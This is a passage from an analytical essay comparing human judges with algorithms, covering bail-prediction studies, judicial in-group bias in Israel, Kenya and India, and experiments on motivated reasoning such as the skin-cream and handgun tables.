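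A benchmark's official answers sometimes differ from what most people think. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks about matters such as morality, irony and social situations. On average, people gave the official answer 69.7% of the time. On a task that asked whether remarks were supportive, they did so only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was labelled unsupportive in the benchmark, but people rated it 69 on average, on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

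A machine that scored 90% on these benchmarks would far outscore people, but perhaps only because it was better at guessing what the benchmarks' designers thought. Some participants may have been careless. Ying and colleagues also deliberately chose subjective tasks, so their result doesn't discredit benchmarks in mathematics or programming. For subjective tasks, they recommend comparing the whole range of a machine's answers with the whole range of people's. This shows whether a machine is like people, which they distinguish from whether it is as good as people. A court that found its judges prejudiced, for example, would be unlikely to want a machine that reproduced their prejudice.

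### Outcomes and spreads

The best way to find out whether people or a machine judge better is to score both against an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. For a bank's analysts, that could be whether a firm later went bankrupt. For doctors reading a scan, it can sometimes be what a later operation found. Scoring against such outcomes also exposes mistakes that all the doctors make.

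Asylum courts have no outcome that would show whether their decisions were right. Nobody can observe what would have happened at home to someone who was allowed to stay. Even if officials tracked everyone a court sent back, those who came to no harm might still have had good reason to fear it, which is all the law requires.

Where there is no independent outcome, researchers can at least publish how widely people differ, not only their average. For example, every judge in one court might grant 30% of claims, while in another court half the judges grant 5% and half grant 55%. A machine that grants 30% would match the average in both courts but no individual judge in the second. A useful report would give each person's results, the number of cases they are based on, and how often two people disagreed on the same case. Burnell and colleagues' proposal to place machines on the distribution of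 human scores would provide some of this information.

Even when the spread of human decisions is published, someone still has to decide which part of it a machine should aim for. Requiring the machine to stay within the human range isn't enough, because on the figures for Colombian applicants in Miami, it could have met that requirement by granting anything from 5% to 88% of claims.

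## What comparisons of judges and algorithms on bail have found

Bail decisions provide the best-studied direct comparison between human and machine decisions, partly because courts record whether released defendants turn up for trial. In asylum cases, by contrast, nobody can observe whether the decision was right.

The comparison is also easier because the legal question is narrower than in sentencing. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the law allowed the judges in the best-known study to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest.

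Like many asylum cases, bail cases reach judges almost at random. In New York City, a defendant's judge depends on who is sitting in a particular courtroom during a particular shift. For *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) started from about 758,000 release decisions made there between 2008 and 2013. They checked that strict and lenient judges who worked the same shifts saw similar defendants.

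### Selective labels

Judges and algorithms are hard to compare mainly because courts learn how defendants behave only after releasing them. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data come from the decision system researchers hope to improve.

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 60, of whom 12 fail to appear. An algorithm would also release 60. The judge released 45 of these too, and 6 of them failed. The judge jailed the other 15, so nobody knows what they would have done. If 20% of them had failed, the algorithm's total would be

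6 + 0.2 × 15 = 9

and it would beat the judge. If 50% had failed, the total would be 13.5 and it would lose.

In effect, the algorithm replaces 15 people whom the judge released, 6 of whom failed, with 15 whom the judge jailed. The algorithm and the judge do equally well if 6 of the 15 replacements (40%) fail, and the algorithm does better only if fewer do.

Judges may jail defendants for reasons that aren't in the file, such as a remark in court about leaving the state. It is therefore risky to assume that jailed defendants, if released, would have behaved like released ones with the same age, charge and record. Making no assumption about their behavior avoids this risk, but the result is nearly useless. Using bail records from another city, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that, without any assumption, the share of judges who did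 worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Random assignment helps with this problem because lenient judges release many of the people whom strict judges would jail. Suppose a more lenient colleague of the first judge gets a comparable 100 defendants, again including 60 whom the algorithm would release. The colleague releases 57 of those 60, and 9 fail. If the other 3 had also been released, the total would have been between 9 and 12 failures. The algorithm therefore does at least as well as the first judge, who had 12.

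In real comparisons, samples vary by chance, and even the most lenient judges jail some of the people whom the algorithm would release. Researchers then have to report a range, as here, or extend the trend from strict to lenient judges to a hypothetical judge who releases all of those people.

### When judges have other aims

A decision can also look like a bad prediction when the judge was in fact weighing other harms. Suppose a judge releases a mother who has a 40% chance of missing court, because her children have nobody else to care for them. The same judge jails a man who has a 20% chance, because he is accused of beating his partner and another attack could kill her. Someone who counts only missed court dates will conclude that the judge misjudged which of the two was more likely to miss court.

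Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. A narrow law reduces it but doesn't remove it, because judges may still disagree about how much worse a violent crime is than a missed hearing, and some may pursue aims that the law doesn't allow.

In a draft of *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) proves that any pattern of bail decisions is consistent with perfect forecasting if a judge's aims may depend on every recorded fact about the defendant, or if jailed defendants might have behaved in any way at all had they been released. A comparison with an algorithm therefore can't show that judges predict badly without both an assumption about what judges want and some way to narrow down how jailed defendants would have behaved.

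### The New York simulation

Recent work starts from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on New York bail records. The algorithm built a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and combined them into a single estimate of risk. The researchers simulated what would have happened if the court had followed these estimates. They used differences between strict and lenient judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions about that behavior.

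In the simulations, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. For example, if a court jails 300 people and 100 of those it releases fail, the algorithm could cut the failures to about 75 or the number in jail to about 174, but not both.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that "crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, though Kleinberg and colleagues report reductions in every category, including violent crime. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that the algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York to the disparate impact of judges' decisions.

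Judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Strict judges jailed more people than lenient judges at every level of risk. If the two groups had ranked defendants in the same order and differed only in how much risk they would accept, the extra people jailed would have been the next riskiest.

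A model trained to copy the judges' decisions also did better than the judges, presumably because it left out the random variation in their decisions. Models of other experts have likewise done better than the experts they copied.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), a study of Harris County, Texas, gives a reason to be careful with that explanation. It found that a few simple conditions could summarise a substantial part of judges' decisions. The researchers then read the court papers for a sample of decisions that their data could not explain. Every one involved an error in the data or forms, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the judge had mentioned but the dataset lacked. A judge can therefore look erratic because the records are incomplete, although a judge who mentions a detail may still be wrong to rely on it.

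The New York figures also depend on assumptions about the judges. Rambachan points out that by pooling the judges' decisions, Kleinberg's team had to assume that the judges shared the same aims, applied them to every kind of defendant and had equally good private information. Courts would also have to follow the algorithm every time to achieve the full simulated gains.

### Mistakes that no permitted aim could excuse

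Rambachan (2024), the published version of the same paper, drops most of these assumptions. It tests, for each judge separately, whether any reasonable aims combined with any private knowledge could justify that judge's decisions.

If a judge's aims may vary with a defendant's race and age but with nothing else on file, the judge's decisions can be compared among defendants of the same race and age group. Within such a group, defendants who had often missed court before and were released failed 45% of the time. Those with clean records whom the same judge jailed would have failed at most 30% of the time, based on the outcomes of similar people released by lenient colleagues.

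No threshold of acceptable risk can produce both results. A judge who released only people below a threshold and jailed only people above it would have to set it at 45% or higher, because the released group failed that often on average, but also at 30% or lower, because that was the jailed group's average risk. Private knowledge can't explain the contradiction, because the averages already reflect whatever the judge learned in court and used to choose between people with similar files.

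Rambachan and Ludwig applied this test to New York's 25 busiest judges, each of whom had heard at least 5,000 cases. The results depend on which facts may affect a judge's aims.

| Facts that may affect the judge's aims | Judges who fail the test | After correcting for running 25 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 |
| Race | 12 | 6 |
| Race and age | 12 | 5 |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 | 8 |

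The correction is needed because a judge can fail the test by chance, and this happens more often when researchers test more judges. The usual summary, that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, refers to five judges.

The other twenty may still predict badly, since the test catches only mistakes that no permitted aim could explain. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 64% of the judges failed. But some judges may fail the test unfairly. For example, single parents might be more likely to miss a hearing because they lack childcare, and judges might be more reluctant to jail them. The records don't include family circumstances, so releasing these parents would look like a forecasting error even if the judge knew the risk and accepted it.

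The clearest mistakes all involved the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and the fifth with the highest. Judges treated these two groups too much alike. When the researchers tested only the defendants in between, every judge passed. These results fit the earlier finding about high-risk defendants but don't independently confirm it, because both studies used the same New York data. New York also changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so today's judges may do better or worse.

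Rambachan's draft scores each way of making bail decisions by a combination of missed court dates and detentions, using the worst result that the data allow. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases at the extremes of predicted risk, where judges made systematic mistakes, never scored worse than leaving every decision to judges and scored up to 20% better. Replacing judges in every case could raise the score or lower it by up to 25%, depending on the weight given to needless detention. Judges may know something useful about the middle cases that is not in the files.

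### Judges who override a score

The New York studies compare judges with algorithms that the judges never saw. Angelova and colleagues instead studied judges who saw a risk score and could override it, in a large mid-Atlantic city that had built its own points-based tool and tested it on local defendants. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and usually a recommendation based on them. The report also included details that the tool did not use, such as the defendant's address and a fuller description of the charges.

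A judge may override the tool because they have a different view of who is risky or because they are willing to accept more risk. To separate these motives, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 defendants out of 100 and the tool recommended releasing 70, they moved the tool's cut-off until it would release 80, and then compared the number of failures. A judge who differed from the tool only in being more lenient would have the same number of failures.

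On average, judges' overrides increased misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the tool at the same release rates. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. The remaining 10% did better than the tool. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

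The successful judges overrode the tool about as often as the less successful ones did, and the defendants involved looked similar on file. They apparently made better use of information the tool left out. The less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also overreacted after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, jailing more low-risk defendants with no detectable effect on misconduct rates.

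In a survey, the successful judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and were more likely to order treatment or counselling than to demand a payment. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but were otherwise similar to their colleagues in background, politics and experience.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the study covers only 62 judges, so the best tenth is about six people. That is enough to suggest that a judge can improve on a score, but not to show that courts should avoid hiring former prosecutors or police officers. The study also doesn't show how these judges would have done without the score, since they all had it.

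### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* filled that gap by randomly giving a judge the score in some cases and withholding it in others. It took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, and used the PSA, the nine-factor formula. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. In each, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go home without paying a deposit. The main outcome was whether the defendant committed a new offence, as measured by arrests.

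Randomisation solves part of the selective labels problem. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 defendants. Nobody knows how many in each half would stay out of trouble on a signature bond, but random assignment makes the number about equal. If 560 people in one half got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble, but only 540 did in the other, then the second half must contain about 20 more people who got cash bail unnecessarily. Researchers can therefore measure the difference the score makes without knowing the total errors in either half.

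The score had little effect on the judge's decisions. When the judge did not see its recommendation, the decision differed from it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Showing the judge the recommendation increased agreement by about 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the error rate.

The trial had no group in which bail was decided by the score alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well such decisions would have done. Even so, following the score alone would clearly have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. The rate of the opposite error, a signature bond followed by a new arrest, generally did not differ significantly.

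The judge's advantage depends on how bad each error is. If an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that leads to a new arrest, the judge is preferable. At lower ratios the result is ambiguous, and the score was not clearly better than the judge at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. Someone who thinks a new arrest is worse than an unnecessary demand for cash can't conclude from this trial that the judge was better. The paper's summary, that replacing the judge gives worse classification performance, is a little too strong.

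The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Its choices were also harsher than the judge's. This result is weak evidence about language models in general, because Llama 3 is now old and had none of the details that a judge hears in court.

These interim results cover about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them to illustrate their method rather than as their final analysis. Some defendants also pay cash bail and go home, so a demand for it does not always lead to jail.

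### Why the results differ

| Study | Court | Algorithm | Did the judges see it? | How strict was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | New York City | A combination of decision trees | No | Matched the judges' jailing rate or crime rate |
| Rambachan | New York City | A statistical rule | No | Varied with the cost given to needless detention |
| Angelova and colleagues | A mid-Atlantic city | A local points score | Yes | Matched each judge's release rate |
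| *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* | Dane County | The PSA and a formula for turning it into a recommendation | In a random half of cases | Fixed by that formula |

The last column probably explains much of the difference in results. In the mid-Atlantic study, the tool and the judge release equal numbers of people, so the comparison shows only which is better at distinguishing defendants by risk. In Dane County, a formula combined the PSA's scores with other information, such as local resources, to recommend cash bail or a signature bond. If that formula recommends cash too readily, it will produce many unnecessary demands for cash even when the scores rank defendants well. The trial therefore tests the scores and the formula together. A more lenient formula might have done better, though it would also have released more people without cash bail who went on to offend.

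The algorithm's sophistication seems to matter less. The mid-Atlantic tool was a simple points score, but Angelova and colleagues found it predicted misconduct nearly as well as an algorithm like the one in the New York simulation. The city developed the tool using data on its own defendants, which may have helped.

The judges differ too. If those in Dane County were as good as the best tenth in the mid-Atlantic city, they would beat a score that most judges could not, but the trial gives no way to check whether they are that good. The trial also focuses on new offences, while the New York studies mainly count missed court dates, and a judge may be better at predicting one than the other.

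Studies partly agree on where a score might help. An analysis of Dane County cases found that the ones that would benefit from showing the judge the score were those in which nearly every warning sign was present, but showing it only in those cases would have reduced the error rate by just one percentage point. Rambachan also found a use for algorithms at the extremes.

### Lay people in the laboratory

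Laboratory studies avoid selective labels by using past defendants whose behaviour is already known. Participants, usually ordinary people recruited online, read a short description of each defendant and predict whether that person will reoffend. They earn more money for more accurate predictions.

In the best-known experiment, which Dressel and Farid published in 2018, people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. *Psychological AI* cites this kind of result as evidence that COMPAS predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

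Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the experiment's design inflated the participants' accuracy. Participants learned after each prediction whether it was right, so they could adjust. In studies without this feedback, people were considerably less accurate. The participants also read descriptions that included only relevant facts, while judges have to deal with police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner in court.

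Judges never find out how the people they jailed would have behaved. This problem, known as selective labels, makes it hard for judges to learn and for researchers to score them. The effect of feedback in these experiments suggests that some of judges' errors come from the way courts are run. A court that regularly told judges what happened to the people they released might get better forecasts without buying a new tool, though none of the participants were judges.

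### What the three views can take from bail

These studies don't consistently favor either judges or algorithms. In the mid-Atlantic city, the score alone would probably have done better than most judges who overrode it. In Dane County, keeping the judge avoided many unnecessary demands for cash. These mixed results are a good reason to test each tool in the court that plans to use it, as Coglianese and Lai recommend, rather than assume it will outperform judges. No algorithm decided real cases alone in these studies, so every result for an algorithm acting alone is an estimate of what would have happened. Comparisons should also include partial automation, since Rambachan's best results came from automating only some of the decisions.

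The best tenth of judges could serve as the benchmark for those who want a standard above the average. The mid-Atlantic tool would pass a test set at the level of the average judge but fail one set at the level of the best tenth. Unlike the careful driver of British law, these judges have a measured record. But they could see the algorithm's score when they made their decisions, so their record shows what good judges can do with a machine's help, not what people can do unaided. A court would also have to measure its own judges' performance to find the best ones, because they can't be identified by their experience or politics.

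Some people value a human decision for reasons other than accuracy, and the studies give a rough idea of how much worse the outcomes are when a judge decides. In the mid-Atlantic city, letting judges override the score led to about 24 more cases of misconduct for every 1,000 people released. Many of these would be missed court dates, so the harm is much less than that of 24 violent crimes, but it isn't trivial. In Dane County, having a judge decide may not have made outcomes any worse.

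Bail decisions are a poor test of mercy, however, because the law in the mid-Atlantic city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They also show that deciding how much risk to accept can be separated from ranking defendants, so a legislature or a judge could set the acceptable risk and leave the ranking to a formula. A hearing would still be useful because the files in Harris County often contained mistakes, which a defendant who is present can point out.

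## In-group bias in human decisions

In-group bias is more favourable treatment of members of one's own group, such as people of the same religion, sex or ethnicity. For example, judges may listen more readily to defendants like themselves, which matters when a defendant points out a mistake in the file. In-group bias differs from a prejudice that all judges share. If Hindu and Muslim judges were equally hard on Muslim defendants, the courts would be unfair to Muslims, but comparing the two groups of judges would not reveal the unfairness.

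### How researchers measure it

A judge who acquits one group more often than another is not necessarily biased, since the evidence against the two groups may differ. Most studies therefore rely on random assignment of cases to judges, as research on asylum and bail does, so that defendants who face a judge from their own group resemble those who don't.

Suppose a court acquits defendants from groups A and B at these rates:

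| | Defendants from A | Defendants from B |
|---|---|---|
| Judges from A | 30% | 20% |
| Judges from B | 26% | 20% |

Judges from group A acquit defendants from group A 10 percentage points more often than defendants from group B. Judges from group B also acquit defendants from A more often, but by 6 points. The estimate of in-group bias is the difference between these gaps, 4 points. It doesn't show which judges are biased, because judges from A may be too lenient with defendants from A, or judges from B may be too harsh on them.

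The estimate also leaves out the 6 points that both sets of judges have in common. These may arise because defendants from A are more often innocent, or because all the judges are prejudiced against B. Ash, Asher and colleagues (2023), in *In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary*, a working paper on criminal courts, accept that their method can't detect such shared prejudice. They add that the method can also count other effects as in-group bias. If women on trial have children more often than men do, and female judges are more lenient towards parents, the estimate will include that leniency.

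### Israel, Kenya and India

One of the largest effects comes from Israeli small claims courts. In *Judicial Ingroup Bias in the Shadow of Terrorism*, Shayo and Zussman (2011) studied disputes between Arabs and Jews, mostly over traffic accidents, from 2000 to 2004, during the second Palestinian uprising. A claim was about 18 percentage points more likely to succeed before a judge of the plaintiff's ethnicity, according to their later summary in *Courts after Conflict* (2014). The bias was larger where attacks near the court had killed more people in the previous year.

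Shayo and Zussman's *Conflict and the Persistence of Ethnic Bias* (2017) found no general decline in judges' in-group bias after violence subsided. According to its appendix, attacks had killed an average of 11.5 people near the court in the year before a trial in the study's first period, compared with almost none for trials in 2007–2010. Bias remained greater in places that had seen more violence, though apparently not because of the judges' own experience of it.

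Each of these disputes was between an Arab and a Jew, so a judge who favoured one side's group had to disfavour the other's. *The cognitive underpinnings of judicial bias* (Chen, Graham and colleagues, 2026) measured bias towards defendants and plaintiffs separately, using 29,363 civil cases between private individuals, mostly from Kenya's higher courts. Defendants won about 44% of the cases. They were about 4 percentage points more likely to win before a judge of the same gender and about 6 points more likely before one of the same ethnicity. Plaintiffs had no detectable advantage when they shared the judge's gender or ethnicity. The gender effect came from female judges, who ruled for women defendants more often than for men, while male judges showed no such preference for men.

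Chen and colleagues suggest that this happens because people feel losses more keenly than gains. When both parties belong to the judge's group, ordering one to pay the other may feel like a loss for the whole group. The evidence for this explanation is thin. It implies that the bias should grow with the sum at stake. As the sum rose, women defendants did worse before male judges but not before female judges. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this could be because female judges protect women or because male judges penalise them. For ethnicity, the sum made no clear difference.

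*Ethnic Bias in Judicial Decision Making*, a study of criminal appeals in Kenya, found that judges were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to grant an appeal from someone of their own ethnicity than one from someone of another ethnicity.

In India, by contrast, Ash, Asher and colleagues (2025) found that sharing the judge's gender or religion made practically no difference, on average, to a defendant's chance of acquittal, even when the victim and the defendant came from different groups. The published study covered more than 5 million criminal cases from 2010 to 2018 and used software to infer gender and religion from names. The working paper's estimates exclude an effect larger than 0.6 percentage points with 95% confidence.

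The exception concerned surnames, which often indicate caste. Defendants who shared a common surname with the judge, such as Kumar or Singh, were no more likely to go free. Those who shared a rare one were about 3 percentage points more likely to, though a few of them may have been the judge's relatives. In the working paper, Ash and colleagues also reported a religious bias of about 2 percentage points during Ramadan, but the evidence was weak and the finding isn't in the abstract of the published version.

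Some judges are harder on their own group. *Judges, Juveniles, and Ingroup Bias* (Depew, Eren and Mocan) found that Black and white judges in one American state's juvenile courts were each more likely to lock up juveniles of their own race than judges of the other race were. Judges may be more lenient toward their own gender, however. *Judicial Gender Match in Juvenile Courts* (Eren, Hjalmarsson and Ozturk, 2026) found that in a Southern state's juvenile courts, female judges, relative to male ones, were 18% less likely to incarcerate girls than boys.

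### How common is it?

Most published studies report a sizeable bias, but they may not be representative of all the studies conducted. Suppose the true bias in some court is 2 points and a study's margin of error is 10 points either way. The study's result will be statistically significant in the expected direction only if its estimate happens to be 10 points or more. If journals accept only such results, every published estimate will be at least five times the true bias.

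Ash and colleagues found signs of publication bias in nine earlier studies with designs like their own. The less precise studies reported larger effects, and many results were only just significant. They estimated that a study with a positive but insignificant effect was about 3% as likely to be published as one with a significant effect. Correcting for this reduced the average effect from 0.24 standard deviations to 0.046. For a decision that goes each way half the time, the effect falls from 12 percentage points to about 2.

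The correction is rough because there are only nine studies and courts really differ. Shayo and Zussman studied courts during a violent conflict, when one would expect an unusually large bias. They found the bias again in new cases from 2007–2010, so the result was probably not due to chance. Still, more than one researcher told Ash and colleagues about abandoning a project on in-group bias after early results showed none.

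Larger studies would help settle the matter. In a court where half of all claims succeed and where judges and parties divide evenly between two groups, researchers would need about 78,000 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 2 percentage points. Even in such a court, Shayo and Zussman's 1,748 cases from 2000–2004 would reliably reveal only a bias of about 13 points or more. Researchers would also have to choose courts without regard to how tense relations between the groups were, and commit to publishing before they knew the result.

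### How opposite biases cancel

Even a very precise average can mislead. Imagine a court with two Hindu judges who hear equal numbers of similar cases and acquit at these rates:

| | Hindu defendants | Muslim defendants |
|---|---|---|
| First judge | 22% | 12% |
| Second judge | 12% | 22% |
| Court as a whole | 17% | 17% |

The first judge favours Hindus by 10 percentage points and the second favours Muslims by the same amount, so the average in-group bias is zero. But a Muslim defendant is nearly twice as likely to go free before the second judge as before the first. If 17% is the right rate for both groups, the court is noisy but unbiased on average, even though both judges treat people differently because of their religion.

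Something like this seems to happen in India. Yoresh and Zou (2026), in *The Lifecycle of Judicial Bias*, used the same court records as Ash and colleagues but estimated each judge's bias separately. The estimates were spread roughly evenly around zero, with some judges favouring defendants of their own religion and others those of a different one. Within the same court, moving from a judge at the 25th percentile of bias to one at the 75th raises a same-religion defendant's chance of acquittal by 7.5 percentage points, relative to that of a defendant of another religion. That is 45% of the average acquittal rate.

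Chance alone would produce some spread in judges' estimated bias. If a neutral judge heard 300 cases, 60 of them with defendants of another religion, and acquitted 17% of each group, chance would typically put the judge's estimated bias about 5 percentage points above or below zero. With many such judges, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles would be about 7 points, nearly as wide as the one in India. This simple calculation probably overstates the role of chance, because Yoresh and Zou compared cases with the same charge in the same court and month, which removes some of the variation.

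They also applied a standard correction that pulls imprecise estimates towards the average, and it hardly changed the spread. More importantly, judges who moved to another court kept their leanings. Each extra point of bias in a judge's cases before the move was associated with about 0.92 points in the cases after it, and luck would not persist like that. Agreement this close is surprising, given how few defendants of another religion many judges see, so it would be good for another team to repeat the analysis.

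Yoresh and Zou also investigated where these leanings come from. They matched the careers of 839 judges in the state of Uttar Pradesh with records of riots between Hindus and Muslims. Judges whose district had a riot during their first five years in the job later favoured their own religion by an extra 0.8 percentage points. These courts acquit fewer than 5% of defendants, so this is about a sixth of the average chance of acquittal. The effect lasted more than ten years into a judge's career, while riots later in a career had no detectable effect.

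Hindu judges who had worked with Muslim judges in those first five years showed little or no bias after a riot, though the statistical evidence that they differed from other Hindu judges was weak. A riot early in a judge's career had a much stronger effect if the judge had also lived through one before the age of six, with about 3 points of extra bias. A childhood riot on its own had no such effect.

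When a strongly biased judge joined a court in India, the average in-group bias of the judges already there rose by about 3 points within a year. This was mainly because some judges who had favoured defendants of the other religion began to treat the two groups more equally. They did so by acquitting fewer defendants of the other religion, so no defendant gained. A researcher who saw only the average would have concluded that the court had become less fair to out-group defendants, and would have missed that individual judges had moved towards equal treatment.

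### Are people neutral between people and machines?

Anyone who compares people with machines may also favour one side. Researchers can test for this bias by showing participants the same work and telling some that a person made it and others that a machine did. Stated preferences, such as those in Bambauer and Risch's survey, measure this bias less directly.

Experiments have found both distrust of algorithms and a preference for their advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, let people watch a statistical model make forecasts, including some wrong ones. Afterwards, these people were less willing to rely on the model, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when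 they believed it came from an algorithm. These findings are compatible if people trust algorithms at first but are less forgiving of their errors than of a person's.

Language models can favour machine-made work too. In *AI–AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), models chose between items such as products and research papers, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models picked the machine-described item more often than human judges did, so better writing probably doesn't explain the whole preference. Newer models may behave differently, but an evaluator who uses a language model to score answers from both people and machines could set the human baseline too low without realising it. Human scorers could err in either direction, depending on what they think of machines.

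### Which judges a machine has to beat

In-group bias varies so much between countries that Coglianese and Lai's comparison has to use local judges. It also needs evidence about individual judges, not just averages, because a defendant usually faces only one judge. In the two-judge court above, a machine that acquitted 17% of each group would leave the averages unchanged but end the unequal treatment.

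A system trained on past decisions might average out the judges' opposite leanings, much as the model of New York's bail judges seemed to leave out their random variation, but it would keep any prejudice the judges shared. Studies of in-group bias can't detect shared prejudice. Detecting it requires some independent evidence of what the right decisions would have been. Bail courts have partial evidence of this kind, which Arnold and colleagues used to measure racial discrimination in New York.

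In-group bias is a strong reason to hold machines to a higher standard than ordinary people. Judges are supposed to ignore a defendant's religion, just as drivers are supposed to be sober, so the typical judge's failure to ignore it shouldn't set the standard for machines. A machine should fail if it favours one religion as much as the Indian judge at the 75th percentile does, even though that much bias is within the human range.

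For people who value a human hearing for its own sake, it matters a great deal who the judge is. In Kenya, members of a group with few judges are less likely to get a sympathetic one. In India, where about 27% of judges are women and 7% are Muslim, Ash and colleagues' results suggest that appointing more of either would barely change how often women or Muslims go free, though it might give them more confidence in the courts. A Muslim defendant who comes before the first judge in the example does get a human hearing, but would have been better off if the coin toss that assigned the judge had decided the case instead.

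## Motivated reasoning in human decisions

A judge may favour defendants of one religion without intending to, because their accounts seem more convincing. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning: weighing evidence in a way that leads to a conclusion one wants.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguishes two goals people can have when they reason. With an accuracy goal, they want the right answer, whatever it is. With a directional goal, they want a particular answer, and this affects what they remember and which rules they apply. Students who want to believe they will do well, for example, may recall their past successes more readily than their failures. They then draw a sensible conclusion from their memories without noticing that those memories are one-sided.

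Kunda argues that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and that they often accept an unwelcome conclusion when the evidence for it is strong. Motivated reasoning should therefore distort decisions most in close cases, where a judge could write a respectable argument for either side.

### Differences of value and of prior belief

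People can disagree about a case without reasoning badly. Suppose two judges both think that a defendant has a 30% chance of committing a crime if released. The first thinks one such crime is as bad as four needless detentions, and so detains anyone whose risk is above

1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

The second thinks a crime and a needless detention are equally bad, which puts the threshold at 50%. The two will decide this case differently even though they read the evidence the same way.

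People with different prior beliefs can also disagree after seeing the same evidence, even if they reason correctly. Suppose one official thinks a policy is 80% likely to cut crime and another thinks it is 20% likely. They then read a study suggesting that it does. Both think the study's result is twice as likely if the policy works as if it doesn't, so both should double their odds. The first official's odds rise from 4:1 to 8:1, or 89%, and the second's rise from 1:4 to 1:2, or 33%. Their reasoning would be motivated if the weight they gave the study depended on the answer they wanted.

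People can give unequal weight to evidence for and against their beliefs without engaging in motivated reasoning. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, point out that when new evidence contradicts much of what someone knows, the most likely explanation may be that its source is unreliable. For example, if your bathroom scales show that you lost 20 kilograms overnight, you should doubt the scales.

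### Skin cream and handguns

The best-known experiment avoids some of these difficulties by using a problem with a correct answer. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed some of their 1,111 American participants the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
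| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than those who didn't. The right method is to compare rates. Of those who used the cream, 223 out of 298 (75%) got better, compared with 107 out of 128 (84%) of those who didn't, so the cream users did worse. Two mistakes make the cream seem to work. One is to compare the 223 users who got better with the 75 who got worse, which ignores the people who went without the cream. The other is to compare the 223 with the 107 non-users who got better, which ignores the different sizes of the groups.

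A second group saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer. For two more groups, the researchers presented the numbers as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, with crime falling in one version and rising in the other. They also tested everyone's numeracy, meaning skill at reasoning with numbers.

Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. When the table was about skin cream, more numerate participants did better, and politics made no meaningful difference. About 75% of the most numerate tenth got the right answer. When the table was about handguns, only 57% of that tenth did, and success depended on whether the answer suited the participant's politics. Highly numerate participants were 45 percentage points more likely to read the handgun table correctly if the data supported their political side than if the data contradicted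 it. Among less numerate participants, the gap was 25 points.

Kahan and colleagues conclude that numerate people use their skill selectively. At first glance everyone sees the same wrong answer. People look again only if they dislike that answer, and the numerate ones then find the mistake. Using their skill this way can serve their interests, because one voter's opinion about handguns changes no policy, but a voter with an unpopular opinion can lose friends.

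The finding became famous because it implies that teaching people to reason better could make them more partisan. The evidence for this was weak from the start. The gap was 20 points larger among the highly numerate, but the margin of error was plus or minus 16 points, so the true difference could have been as small as 4.

### What survived replication

The original researchers suggested that some attempts to repeat their result had failed because the samples were small or unrepresentative. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, addressed this objection by studying 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. They committed to their analysis in advance and used five topics, including gun control, immigration and tax.

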